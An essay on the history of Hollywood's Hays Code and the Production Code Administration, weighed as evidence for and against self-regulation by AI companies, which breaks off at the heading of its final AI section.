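# The Hays Code as a precedent for self-regulation by AI companies

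## Why Hollywood wrote its own rules, 1907 to 1934

The Motion Picture Production Code, usually called the Hays Code, was a set of rules about what films could show. The major US studios adopted it in 1930, began to enforce it strictly in 1934 and dropped it in 1968. Its popular name comes from Will Hays, the politician who led the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA, or Hays Office), from 1922 to 1945. The studios adopted the Code largely to keep governments from censoring films, and no government wrote or enforced it.

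That history bears on the open question of whether AI companies can regulate themselves well enough that the state doesn't have to. Supporters of self-regulation can cite the Code as a set of private rules that held for decades without a federal law, while skeptics can cite the harm those rules did. Few writers apply the Code itself to AI, and most of the argument relies on studies of self-regulation in film and other industries.

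*Preemptive self-regulation* means rules that an industry imposes on itself to make government regulation seem unnecessary. It differs from *federal preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, but film companies in the early 1920s were drawn to both. *Newer Issues in Motion-Picture Situation*, an article in The Educational Screen from about 1923, reported talk that some companies would welcome federal control if it freed them from the conflicting standards of states and cities. Hays opposed political censorship at every level. In the memoir chapter *The First Year in Hollywood, 1922-1923*, he contrasted self-regulation with "regulation from without" and argued that an industry has as much right and duty to govern itself as citizens have. A 1940 monograph for Congress, in the series *Investigation of concentration of economic power*, attributed a more practical motive to the studios,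 which wanted to keep films just decent enough that the drive for censorship would not revive.

### The threat of censorship

Chicago was the first city to censor films, under a 1907 ordinance that let the police decide which ones were fit to show. Theatre owners sued and lost in 1909. According to Nakkab's *Lights, Camera, Action! How Hollywood Avoided Eternal Federal Censorship*, the Illinois Supreme Court reasoned that any person of wholesome mind knows what "immoral" and "obscene" mean.

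States followed. *Motion Pictures*, a study of film legislation (Young, 1922), lists six that had boards of censors by the spring of 1922: Pennsylvania, Ohio, Kansas, Maryland, New York and Virginia. Before anyone could show a film in one of these states, its distributor had to submit it to the board, pay a fee of one to three dollars a reel and make any cuts the board ordered. In the year to November 1918, Pennsylvania's board condemned 450 of 11,460 reels and made 6,142 cuts. But some film men reportedly backed the Ohio board at its start, and theatre owners elsewhere saw official approval as protection against local complaints.

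The companies that objected to censorship went to court, arguing among other things that censoring films before exhibition violated freedom of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice Joseph McKenna's opinion held that showing films was a business like any other spectacle and not part of the press. It called films "capable of evil, having power for it, the greater because of their attractiveness", in a passage quoted in the pamphlet *What shocked the censors!* (1933). The free-speech reasoning concerned the guarantee in Ohio's constitution, but in practice the ruling left films without free-speech protection, and by 1922 Young treated the constitutionality of censorship as beyond doubt.

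In September 1921 the comedian Roscoe "Fatty" Arbuckle faced criminal charges in California over a woman's death. On September 11 Philadelphia's mayor banned all his films from the city's screens, and officials in Los Angeles, Chicago, New York and other cities did the same, although the charges were unproven. Popular accounts such as American Heritage's *Hollywood cleans its act* trace the founding of the MPPDA to the uproar over actors' conduct and salacious films. The history that accompanies the MPPDA's archive at Flinders University gives much less weight to the scandals than to New York's censorship law and a Federal Trade Commission complaint that charged the largest studio, Famous Players-Lasky, with monopolizing first-run theatres. The dates support the archive's account, since the law passed in May 1921 and the complaint followed in August, both before the Arbuckle scandal.

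Later histories often say that the industry faced nearly a hundred censorship bills in 37 states in 1921. The two accounts closest to the events both give 36 states. Young took the number from a trade yearbook for 1920, which printed a forecast that the industry's association would be fighting censorship in 36 states the following winter. The Educational Screen reported that 36 legislatures received bills in 1921 and that 34 of them voted the bills down. That leaves two states, but three passed laws that year. New York and Florida did so, according to *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1933), and Massachusetts passed one that went to a referendum. The Educational Screen's figure of 36 may also just repeat Young's. It is safe to say that bills came up in most states in 1921, and that nearly all of them failed before the Hays Office existed.

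Bills in Congress failed too. In December 1915 Representative Hughes of Georgia proposed a federal film commission inside the Bureau of Education, and Representative Appleby of New Jersey revived the idea in February 1922. Representative Upshaw of Georgia introduced the most sweeping version in December 1925. According to *Official Censorship Legislation* (1926), his bill would have had a federal commission license films, censor scripts and supervise shooting. The commission would have regulated the business as well as the films. It could have fixed film rentals and ticket prices, and everyone in the trade, down to the costumers, would have had to register with it.

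### From advice to a written code

The industry's first answer was the National Board of Censorship, set up in New York in 1909 and renamed the National Board of Review in 1915. Film companies paid it to review their pictures. It rejected few and had no legal power over those it rejected. Its stamp appeared on almost every reel in the country, and The Educational Screen complained that audiences mistook it for a government seal. In 1921 the industry's trade association, the National Association of the Motion Picture Industry, tried again with "Thirteen Points" on film content. New York passed its censorship law anyway, and the association collapsed.

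The studios then looked for someone with political influence and chose Hays, who was Postmaster General and had chaired the Republican National Committee during Warren Harding's winning presidential campaign. He accepted the job, which paid $100,000 a year, on January 14, 1922. Critics immediately said that the industry had hired a "fixer" to shield it from legislators. In *The memoirs of Will H. Hays*, Hays (1955) denied having been one but acknowledged that some of the film men may have wanted a "mouthpiece".

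The timing makes it doubtful that the new MPPDA held off censorship mainly through "voluntary restraint in production", as the monograph for Congress says. The biggest early victory came in 1922, when Massachusetts voters rejected their state's censorship law by almost three to one, as *The motion picture industry* (1933) records. The association had no system for vetting content until 1924. It did have a general counsel, Charles Pettijohn, with a network of political allies in the states and cities. Self-regulation added to government censorship rather than replacing it. No further states set up censorship boards, but the association never got rid of the existing ones, and more than 60 percent of domestic film sales still came from places with official censors.

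The film historian Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, thinks the studios always worried more about antitrust action than about content, because antitrust action could have separated them from their theatres. Concessions on morals cost them less than concessions to independent theatre owners would have, and the public cared more about morals.

The first vetting system, the "Formula" of 1924, covered only the books and plays that studios wanted to adapt. In 1927 the MPPDA issued a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". It named eleven subjects to avoid, including the drug trade and ridicule of the clergy, and twenty-six to handle with care, including safe-cracking and sympathy for criminals. A committee under Irving Thalberg, the head of production at MGM, compiled the list from what state and foreign censors already cut, so a producer who followed it gave up little that censors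 would have allowed. Colonel Jason Joy, who ran the MPPDA's Studio Relations Committee in Hollywood, could only advise producers. His best argument was that studios would save money by not filming scenes that censors would remove, and it persuaded some producers. Nakkab reports that producers submitted 21 percent of their scripts for review in 1929.

A local censor could cut a scene from a silent film without much harm, but a cut in an early sound print put the picture and speech out of sync. Producers now wanted something firmer than advice, so that they could settle disputes before shooting. They also wanted looser rules, following Thalberg's theory that dialogue could delicately handle subjects silent pictures had to avoid. Meanwhile, the Protestant press was attacking Hays, and independent theatre owners were telling their neighbours that the big studios forced indecent films on them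 through block booking, which meant renting films only in bundles. By the autumn of 1929, film content was one of the few areas in which the association could still show that it was useful.

The Code's moral language came from Chicago, where Pettijohn had sought the Catholic archbishop's help in getting the city's censorship ordinance repealed. That brought in Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, who proposed a code that set out moral principles as well as prohibitions. Quigley recruited Father Daniel Lord, a Jesuit, to draft it. Thalberg, who had a rival draft, thought that films existed to entertain and had far less influence on people than people had on them. Lord thought that filmmakers had a duty to build "right ideals" because films reached everyone, including children and criminals, and affected them more strongly than books or plays did. Joy spent January 1930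 trying to merge the two drafts. On February 10, Lord presented the Catholic draft to the producers in Los Angeles. A committee of producers condensed it, and the MPPDA published the result on March 31.

Three general principles opened the Code:

- No film should "lower the moral standards of those who see it", and so none should win the audience's sympathy for crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin.
- Films should present "correct standards of life", subject only to the needs of drama and entertainment.
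- No film should ridicule law, "natural or human", or create sympathy for breaking it.

The "particular applications" that followed the Code's broad principles were closer to the list of 1927. Adultery could figure in a plot, but a film could not justify it or make it attractive. The Code banned the depiction of sexual relationships between black and white people. A section on repellent subjects, which Film Daily (1945) reprinted, called for good taste in scenes of hangings, third-degree police methods and surgical operations. The text did not specify how the broad principles governed the specific rules. A studio could obey every specific rule and still make a film that Lord thought immoral.

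### Why the Code held so weakly before 1934

In 1930 the MPPDA kept secret both the Catholic role in drafting the Code and the Resolution for Uniform Interpretation, which set out how the Code would be enforced. Under the Resolution, studios did not have to submit scripts, and each company was responsible for changing its own finished films. If a studio and Joy's office disagreed, a jury of the member companies' heads of production made the final decision, and each juror might soon need a favourable ruling from the others. In December 1932 this jury cleared *A Farewell to Arms*, accepting the argument that the quality of Ernest Hemingway's novel excused a technical breach. The association had no penalty for a studio that ignored it. Quigley saw at the time that the producers had agreed to a document they could evade.

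The Depression then made it profitable to evade the rules. About 70 percent of the major studios' revenue came from first-run theatres with mostly adult audiences, and studios short of cash made films for those audiences. Companies that depended more on neighbourhood and small-town theatres tended to cooperate more. The MPPDA tightened the procedure in September 1931. Studios had to submit scripts, and Joy's office had to approve finished films and could appeal the jury's decisions to the association's board. At the same time, the producers banned new gangster films and turned instead to sex, which Joy called "the nearest thing at hand and pretty generally sure-fire".

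MGM's *Red-Headed Woman* (1932) shows how the incentives worked. Jean Harlow plays a woman who rises socially through a series of affairs and ends the film in luxury, unpunished. A melodrama could have passed by making the character suffer, but Anita Loos wrote the script as a comedy. Joy admired Thalberg but called his proposed script "the worst ever", and the film was still released. Maltby reports that Joy worried more that the other studios would accuse the office of favouring MGM and then try to outdo the picture. MGM kept the receipts from a daring film, while the whole industry faced the public's anger. Joy left that year for a production job at Fox.

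The threat of government censorship also no longer persuaded some producers to follow the Code. When Hays complained about "sex pictures" in August 1932, the film executive Joe Schenck replied that if the association insisted on the Code, producers would drop it, even if every state then set up its own censors. Preemptive self-regulation depends on companies fearing the government more than lost sales, and at least Schenck did not.

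The Code probably worked on words and single scenes from the start, but failed on whole plots at the studios that most needed a hit, and those were the films that critics noticed. Films made between 1930 and 1934 are often called "pre-Code", on the view that the studios ignored the Code until 1934. Flinders University's history of the MPPDA rejects the label as "completely inaccurate". Maltby is one of the archive's two chief researchers, so that verdict and Maltby's own are not independent, but there is evidence for them. Because of the Code, censor boards ordered 30 to 50 percent fewer cuts. The usual picture of a lawless Hollywood rests on about twenty-five films, roughly one percent of the features made in those years. Hays and other insiders also had a reason to exaggerate the early failure, because it made the reform of 1934 look like a rescue. However, Warner Bros. was submitting neither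 scripts nor prints in October 1930, and in September 1932 Joy counted 24 films about illicit sex, all prominent, among the 111 in production.

By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organizations had called for federal regulation of the industry. With Franklin Roosevelt newly in office and the banks closed, Hays called the MPPDA's board together on the night of March 5, 1933 and persuaded it to recommit to the Code. Letters to the studios that used to begin "it is recommended" now began "it is inadmissible", and Warner Bros. had to revise *Baby Face* before releasing it. By August, Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on Hays's staff, was in effect running the Studio Relations Committee. He found that producers still treated the Code as something to get around, and concluded that only outside pressure would change that. That pressure came in 1934 from the Legion of Decency,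 a Catholic boycott campaign, after which the studios gave Breen a stronger office, the Production Code Administration.

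## The case for the Code as a model: a voluntary rule that came to bind

Breen helped arrange the outside pressure while he was working for Hays. Maltby describes how Breen, Quigley, Lord and other prominent Catholics wrote to each other almost constantly, planning a boycott of theatres. By late August 1933 Breen had persuaded the bishop of Los Angeles to propose that the American bishops condemn bad films at their November meeting. The bishops then formed a committee on motion pictures, which announced the Legion of Decency on April 11, 1934. Catholics who joined signed a pledge that condemned "salacious motion pictures" and promised to stay away from any film that offended "decency and Christian morality".

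The Legion began as little more than a publicity campaign. Its planners wanted to frighten producers into enforcing the Code they already had, without doing the industry serious financial harm. They also stayed out of the campaigns against block booking and for federal regulation, which could have harmed the studios far more.

### The machinery of 1934

The studios gave way within about two months. On June 13 the MPPDA amended its rules for enforcing the Code and created the Production Code Administration (PCA), with Breen in charge. From July 1, no member company could release a film, or show one in its theatres, without the PCA's certificate of approval, or seal. The fine for breaking this rule was $25,000. The producers also lost the jury on which they had judged one another's films, so a studio that disagreed with Breen now had to appeal to the association's board in New York.

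Breen's staff read scripts before shooting and watched finished films before certifying them. In an example Maltby gives, Columbia submitted a draft script in August 1939 for the comedy that became *His Girl Friday*. Breen himself asked for few changes. He wanted the word "lousy" removed, along with any suggestion that one character was a prostitute. Most of his other points were warnings about other censors. He said the British board would not pass a character who seemed insane, and that places without capital punishment would probably cut a shot of the gallows, so the studio should film an alternative. In a separate letter he warned that the script might offend newspapermen, a matter of industry policy rather than the Code. Five days later he met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks, and they settled everything amicably.

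*Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018), a legal history of film regulation, reports that the PCA rejected only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions between 1935 and 1945, and later passed 13 of those 40. The *His Girl Friday* letters suggest that rejections were rare because studios knew the rules and fixed most problems beforehand, rather than because the office was weak. Advertising went through a parallel review, with fines of $1,000 to $5,000, according to *Investigation of concentration of economic power*.

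### Why a studio obeyed

Losing access to theatres was probably a larger penalty than the better-known $25,000 fine. The five largest companies (Paramount, Twentieth Century-Fox, Warner Bros., RKO and Loew's, the parent of MGM) agreed to show only PCA-approved films in their theatres. Piepenburg, relying on Michael Conant's *Antitrust in the Motion Picture Industry* (1960), reports that these companies owned 70 percent of the first-run theatres in the nation's major cities.

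Suppose a studio expected a film to earn it $500,000. At the majors' usual share of 70 percent, first-run theatres would bring in $350,000 of that. If the film then could not play in 70 percent of those theatres, the studio would lose about $245,000, nearly ten times the fine. On the same assumptions, the lost bookings would cost more than the fine for any film expected to earn the studio more than about $51,000.

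This calculation is rough, because a company's share of theatres isn't the same as its share of revenue, and Conant's figure covers only the major cities. But the estimate may well be too low, because it leaves out later runs. Other theatres chose films based on first-run earnings, so a film that the big chains turned away would also have done badly in the neighbourhoods and small towns.

Even a studio that owned theatres depended on the certificate. To release a film without one, it would have had to break the agreement in its own theatres, and it would still have needed the other four chains, which were strong in different parts of the country. After July 1934 most of a film's receipts depended on the certificate. No law required any of this, so the Code was still voluntary in that sense, but it came to bind because the companies that had written it also controlled the theatres where films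 made their money.

Compliance was also tolerable for the studios because, Maltby argues, the Code let them go on selling the same film to adults and children. Writers learned to hint at things that an experienced viewer would understand and a child would miss, and the studio could deny having put them there. The historian Ruth Vasey calls this "the principle of deniability". A rule that had driven away the studios' adult audience would have been much harder to enforce, whatever the penalty.

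### The two figures behind the success story

The fullest modern case for the Code as a success comes from *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021). The three management scholars were writing about Facebook, Google and Amazon, and looked at older industries for evidence that firms can police themselves. They report that by 1945 the PCA oversaw the making of 95 percent of all US films, and that the number of "problem films" that New York's censors wanted to cut or ban fell by 70 percent between 1934 and 1940.

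The date given for the 95 percent figure is off by three years. Cusumano and colleagues take the figure from Piepenburg, who takes it from Conant and dates it to the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. The year 1945 may come from the count of rejected submissions in the same passage, which ends that year. The error hardly matters. A more important limitation is that the figure measures how many films went through the PCA and doesn't directly show how much the PCA changed them.

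The 70 percent figure comes closer to measuring an effect. Cusumano and colleagues attribute it to New York's censorship authority, citing Laura Wittern-Keller's history *Freedom of the Screen* (2008). New York is a useful case because *What shocked the censors!* described its board in 1933 as among the most thorough of the six state boards and yet typical of them. But state censors had been growing stricter in the early 1930s, so a count that starts in 1934 probably starts from a high point, and part of the fall may reflect censors becoming more lenient. Also, since the Code's specific rules followed the censors' own cuts, a fall in cuts shows that Breen had become good at predicting the censors. This saved distributors money and trouble, but neither figure measures whether audiences were better off.

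### When self-regulation works

Cusumano and colleagues begin with a problem that the business scholar Ian Maitland described in 1985. A firm that restrains itself cannot know whether its rivals will do the same, so every firm does less than it would if it could trust the others. Cusumano and colleagues therefore argue that self-regulation works best when an industry has few firms that resemble and depend on one another, and when those firms can monitor and punish breaches.

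For self-regulation to work, firms must also believe that the threat of government regulation is credible and that the rules won't ruin their business. Most firms will do little without that threat, and even with it, they would rather lobby or sue than accept very expensive rules.

Self-regulation appears to have worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and observers credit it with making plants safer. Chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, after the disaster at Bhopal in India, but empirical studies found that it mostly failed to produce substantial environmental improvements. The nuclear industry was small and its firms ran similar businesses. The chemical industry included many small companies with little stake in its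 reputation, and its programme had weak monitoring. Nuclear operators also answered to a single federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish firms that cheated, while two agencies shared authority over chemical companies.

The video game industry's experience is closer to film's. At a Senate hearing in 1993, a senator told the industry that Congress would police it if it could not police itself. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a government ratings commission and promised to push it through unless the companies acted first. The companies then set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. At first, a publisher paid $500 and sent in a 30-minute tape of a game's most graphic scenes for a small group of adults to watch and rate. The board audits shops to see whether they check buyers' ages, and it can fine publishers up to $1 million for incomplete or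 misleading submissions. Almost every game on sale in the United States and Canada now has a rating. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission judged the industry's code stronger than those for music and film.

A rating is a much lighter burden than the Code was, because it labels a game without restricting its contents. Cusumano and colleagues name the later system of age ratings as the film example that fits their conditions, and they treat the Code as an earlier step towards it.

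Cigarette advertising supports the case less well. In the 1960s the tobacco companies adopted their trade body's suggestion to avoid sponsoring programmes for the young, yet the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The companies eventually offered to leave broadcasting in return for immunity from antitrust law, and Congress banned the advertisements anyway. Cusumano and colleagues count "curbs on tobacco ads" among the cases that fit, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of how little the voluntary curbs did.

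Hollywood had a handful of similar companies that needed one another's theatres, and the Code's rules left them a profitable business. In both respects it resembled the nuclear power industry. But it had no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the companies enforced the Code loosely until a church threatened a boycott. Cusumano and colleagues also describe this, and they acknowledge that outside pressure on firms can be economic or social as well as regulatory. The film case supports that broader claim better than it supports their emphasis on the state.

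These cases are not a proper test of the theory. Cusumano and colleagues call their sample small and exploratory, and they say that the industries they picked already matched the conditions in which earlier scholars expected self-regulation to succeed. A proper test would also need concentrated industries that faced a credible threat and still failed to regulate themselves.

### Who applies the argument to AI

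Macmillan's textbook chapter *The First Amendment beyond the Printed Page* notes that people often bring up the film industry's model when they discuss how to regulate video games and the Internet. The connection to AI is less direct. In *Industry Self-Regulation*, written soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Reicin urges companies to start drafting realistic guidelines at once, and cites the study by Cusumano and colleagues for the view that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government action. Reicin doesn't mention the film code, and so applies the conditions for self-regulation to AI without the history behind them. Reicin also heads BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulatory programmes, and so has a professional interest in self-regulation.

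Gavoor (2026), a law professor at George Washington University, makes the most ambitious version of this case in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. He argues that Congress is too slow and divided, and federal agencies too constrained by recent Supreme Court rulings, to govern AI in the near term, so private bodies will have to do much of the governing. The strongest of these bodies would write enforceable rules, audit companies, and punish violators by withdrawing membership, certification or access to the market. Withdrawing market access is very close to what the PCA did with theatres, though the article's abstract does not mention film. The abstract names antitrust law as the main limit on such bodies. The film companies faced the same problem. Piepenburg notes that the MPPDA's own lawyers later advised dropping the $25,000 fine for fear that it broke antitrust law.

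City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes Gavoor as writing that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". The magazine recommends the plan to technology executives as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Critics object to this effect. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, fathomai warns that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules while giving only the appearance of accountability. Both sides assume that private rules hold off public ones, and the Code is one of the longest-running cases for testing that assumption.

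### Did the Code prevent federal censorship?

The historian Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, credits the PCA with a crucial part in "fending off governmental control". Congress never passed a general law to censor films, but federal bills had also failed before the Code existed. American Heritage mentions a single exception, a 1912 law that banned the shipment of boxing films between states. Since the outcome was the same with and without the Code, it cannot by itself show that the Code made the difference.

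Strict enforcement did not end the pressure from legislators either. Hays recalled a trade paper's report that more than 50 bills against the industry were under consideration early in 1935, half a year after the certificates began. Many of these may have concerned trade practices such as block booking, which Hays goes on to discuss. The state boards also continued to operate. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s, still lists state and local censors among the parties Hollywood had to negotiate with. A court ruling eventually removed most of them. According to Piepenburg, the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), three years before the Code ended, invalidated the censorship statutes of Maryland, New York, Virginia and Kansas, among others.

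A defender of the Code could reply, with good evidence, that the danger to the industry in 1933 was greater than any before it. The Motion Picture Research Council, a reform group with prominent backers, had sponsored twelve studies of how films affected young people, which found that films mainly reinforced values their audiences already held. A popular digest, *Our Movie-Made Children*, picked out the most lurid confessions instead, and the council used the publicity to demand federal regulation. Maltby calls those demands a profound threat to the industry.

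Under the New Deal's National Recovery Administration, each industry agreed a code of conduct with the government. Catholic campaigners hoped to write the Production Code into the film industry's code, which would have made violations subject to government penalties. The final text contained only a general pledge to "maintain right moral standards", and the scheme collapsed in May 1935.

So if the Code ever held off federal control, it most likely did so in 1934, and even then the Catholic bishops who organized the boycott were much of the reason. Maltby reports that the Church opposed government regulation of films because it did not want the state to claim authority over moral teaching. The bishops therefore had reason to prefer a strict private code to a federal one. By accepting Breen's office, the studios probably kept millions of Catholics from joining the Protestant and educational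 groups that wanted a law. We can't test this, but if this reading is right, the studios avoided federal control by coming to terms with the Church, which meant letting its preferred censor decide what nearly every American film could show.

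## The case for the Code as a warning: private censorship, protected interests and collapse

Giving one office that much power had drawbacks that a count of rejected films doesn't show. Critics of the Code point to the subjects it kept off the screen, the studios' own stake in the rules, and how quickly studios began to break those rules once they had lost their theatres.

### Bans that no law required

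No federal law stopped a film from showing a love affair between a black and a white character, or between two men. The Code banned both, the first by name and the second as "sex perversion". Even audiences in places without official censors got the same films as everyone else.

The rules on crime also changed plots. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, the husband has killed his first wife and gets away with it. In Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film, she dies in an accident, because the Code did not let a murderer go unpunished. Maltby reports that Breen also wanted to dilute what he saw as radical propaganda in *Winterset*, and suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic".

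Piepenburg argues that the Code made no allowance for context or artistic merit. Breen's office passed the political novel *For Whom the Bell Tolls* only after cuts to key scenes, and rejected another, *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's story of a dictatorship in the United States, because of its whole theme. Maltby, however, says MGM dropped the Lewis film in 1936 for business reasons, after spending $200,000 on the rights. Lewis called this a threat to free speech. The editor of a trade paper replied that it mattered about as much as a meatpacker's decision to discontinue a brand of ham. The two accounts can both be true, since a studio that expected trouble from Breen and from foreign governments had a good business reason to stop.

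In 1946 Mary Pickford, a co-owner of United Artists, charged that the Code favoured the five largest companies over independent producers, and that Breen's office acted as "both Congress and the Supreme Court". Howard Hughes had made a similar complaint in court over his film *The Outlaw*. Breen's office had certified the film after some cuts, but the association's advertising office rejected posters that emphasised Jane Russell's body. Hughes used them anyway, and the association withdrew the certificate. Hughes argued that the large studios had won approval for similar material. The court called his object "a selfish one" and refused to intervene.

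Hughes is a weak example of a victim of the Code, because his company had joined the association and agreed to its rules, and *The Outlaw* made money without a certificate. A producer with less money would have been worse off, since the only appeal within the system went to a board that the large companies controlled.

Maltby answers the charge of overreach by arguing that the Code was a symptom of the studios' commercialism and not the cause of their timidity. The studios wanted to sell every film to everyone, everywhere, and would have avoided most of the same subjects without a written code. Married couples on screen slept in single beds, for instance, because British censors required it. Breen's power was also limited, because although he could refuse a certificate to a finished film, his comments on scripts were only advice. Writers often put in material they expected to lose so they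 could bargain for something else.

This is persuasive for much of what the Code restricted, and perhaps even for race. Koppes notes that the South, a fairly small market, had particular influence over how films portrayed it. But the Code also kept any one studio from finding out whether a forbidden subject would sell. When the office allowed *Pinky* (1949), about a black woman who passes for white and is engaged to a white man, studios still had to worry about southern theatres. Attitudes had changed since the 1930s, so *Pinky* is not decisive evidence, but it suggests that the rule itself had kept some films from being made.

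### Industry policy

Breen also enforced what the association called "industry policy", which was not in the Code. Its purpose was to keep films from offending anyone powerful enough to cause the industry trouble, including newspapers, professional groups, large companies and foreign governments.

His warning about the newspapermen in *His Girl Friday* came under this policy. Columbia's script was a remake of *The Front Page*, whose 1931 film version had upset newspaper publishers and editors. Columbia also antagonized the Washington press corps and the Senate with *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington*, released in October 1939, which showed reporters as lovable drunks who tolerated corruption. Hays warned Breen that Columbia would be in trouble if it repeated the offence so soon. The studio agreed to cut the drunken newspapermen, and the press took the film in good humour. The remake turned a satire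 on Chicago politics into a romantic comedy, which was politically safer and which most critics consider the better film.

Breen denied that there was anything "sinister" in rejecting a story that had a US senator as the villain, showed police officials as dishonest or criticized bankers as a class. After 1934, he distinguished less and less in his letters between rulings under the Code, forecasts of what censors would cut and requests for the industry's sake. A ruling could deny a studio its certificate, while forecasts and requests were supposed to be advice. In 1936 his office bound some of its decisions into volumes and sent them to legislators to show how well self-regulation worked, but liberal critics found evidence of political censorship in them.

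The office could also serve aims that the studios had not chosen. In December 1937 Breen, whose job was to protect the studios from censors, proposed to contacts in the Vatican using Catholic pressure on foreign governments to get films with divorce or "Communist propaganda" banned in enough countries to make them unprofitable.

### Morals and the control of theatres

Maltby argues that the dispute over morals drew attention away from the studios' control of distribution and moved the dispute over profits "onto another arena". The independent theatre owners who blamed block booking for indecent films had joined forces with religious reformers, but their own quarrel with the studios was about money. Hays gave the reformers much of what they wanted on content, while the theatre owners gained little.

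The settlement of July 1934 fits the argument well. The studios let theatre owners cancel older films that drew genuine moral protests. Many people mistook this concession for a suspension of block booking, and it won more favourable press than the creation of Breen's office did. The Senate passed a bill to prohibit block booking in 1938 and again in 1940, but the House never voted on it.

By then the method was failing. Monticone (2025) observes in *Beyond the Code* that moral panics had faded by the end of the 1930s, leaving the studios' economic power exposed to the Roosevelt administration's antitrust lawyers. The Justice Department sued in July 1938, alleging among other things that the large companies used the Code to keep controversial and innovative films off the market, which protected them from competitors. An internal review at the association then recommended that Breen stop asking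 whether a film on a controversial subject was "desirable" and ask only whether it was fair and honest. His staff became more careful about objecting to political films such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, so in this case government pressure gave filmmakers more freedom.

Maltby's argument shows who gained from the moral dispute, but it doesn't prove that anyone staged it for that purpose. The reformers' anger was real, and the theatre owners themselves had linked morals to trade. Monticone also cautions against treating the association as a simple instrument of the large studios, since its members fought constantly over what it should do. Yet the same history suggests that even the association's critics inside the industry valued Breen's Production Code Administration. When studio publicists tried to strip the Hays Office of its functions in the early 1940s, its staff complained that the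 publicists meant to keep the Production Code Administration and take over everything else.

### How the Code collapsed

The antitrust suit eventually removed the main penalty for ignoring the Code. A settlement in 1940 delayed the outcome, but the Supreme Court found in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) that the studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and had favoured large theatre chains over small ones. The studios had to give up their theatres, and the chains' new owners could book films with or without a certificate.

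Four years later the Court also reduced the threat of government censorship. New York had revoked the licence for *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini, because some Catholics thought it mocked the birth of Christ. Its independent distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) the justices unanimously gave films the free-speech protection that *Mutual Film* had denied them. Koppes points out that the large studios had never brought such a challenge after 1915. He thinks government censorship may even have suited them, because it gave the few dominant companies a stable framework to work within.

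Meanwhile, obeying the Code was becoming more expensive. Television let people watch films at home, under rules even stricter than Hollywood's, so theatres needed something television could not offer. They found it in foreign films, which were made without regard to the Code. In 1953 United Artists released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* without a certificate. It was a comedy about a young woman who plays two suitors against each other while announcing that she will stay a virgin until marriage. No member of the association had distributed an uncertified film before, and this one succeeded. So did Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955), which earned Frank Sinatra an Oscar nomination for playing a heroin addict, and Billy Wilder's *Some Like It Hot* (1959).

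Other studios avoided the rule less openly. Columbia had promised not to distribute films without certificates, but the promise did not cover subsidiaries. In 1956 Columbia bought a distributor of foreign art films and used it to release *And God Created Woman*. Within about a decade all the major studios were distributing foreign art films.

The office tried to survive by relaxing its rules. In 1956 the association rewrote the Code to allow stories about interracial relationships and prostitution. *The Pawnbroker*, a film about a Holocaust survivor, failed review in 1964 because it showed bare breasts. The association then voted six to three to grant it an exception as a "special and unique case". In 1966 the office passed *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* with most of its strong language intact. After *Blow-Up* was refused a certificate, MGM released it that same year under the name of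 a company it had created for the purpose.

Jack Valenti, who became the association's president in 1966, replaced the Code with age ratings in November 1968. Scholars disagree about why. Valenti cited weaker studios, more independent filmmakers, a changing culture and the risk of government action. Piepenburg suspects that the risk of government action mattered most. That spring the Supreme Court had struck down a Dallas ordinance that classified films by age, but only because it was too vague, so other cities could write clearer ones. Valenti believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to start classifying films, and there was talk in the Senate of a federal system. The cultural changes explain why the Code stopped working, but the Dallas case better explains why the association acted when it did. On that reading, the ratings, like the Code, were self-regulation meant to preempt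 government action.

The first ratings were G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for films that children under sixteen could see only with a parent or guardian, and X for films they could not see at all. M later became PG and PG-13. The association had never trademarked X, so pornographers adopted it, and NC-17 eventually replaced it.

Ratings restrict filmmakers far less than the Code did, but the industry still has a stake in them. Piepenburg cites *This Paper Is Not Yet Rated*, a 2014 paper by economists Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae, which found that films rated G, PG or PG-13 earned an average of $67 million in the United States between 2000 and 2011, while films rated R or NC-17 averaged $34 million. The gap gives studios a reason to want the milder rating for a violent film that teenagers would pay to see, although it doesn't show that ratings caused the difference, since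 expensive films are often made for families. According to researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, violent films often get a PG-13 by leaving out blood and suffering. Price, Palsson and Gentile compared ratings across countries and found that the United States gives sex the most weight, although evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. American parents may simply worry more about sex, so this doesn't prove that the studios' interests shape the ratings.

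In the Code's defence, the certificate system lasted 34 years, twenty of them after the *Paramount* ruling, although enforcement had grown lax well before the end. Most studios went on seeking certificates well after the penalty for doing without one had shrunk. It is also not obviously a failure that a system of censorship ended after the courts recognized a right to free speech. But the collapse shows that the Code relied on studio-owned theatres and a believable threat of censorship, neither of which its creators could guarantee. The courts took away the first and much of the second.

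### The warning applied to AI

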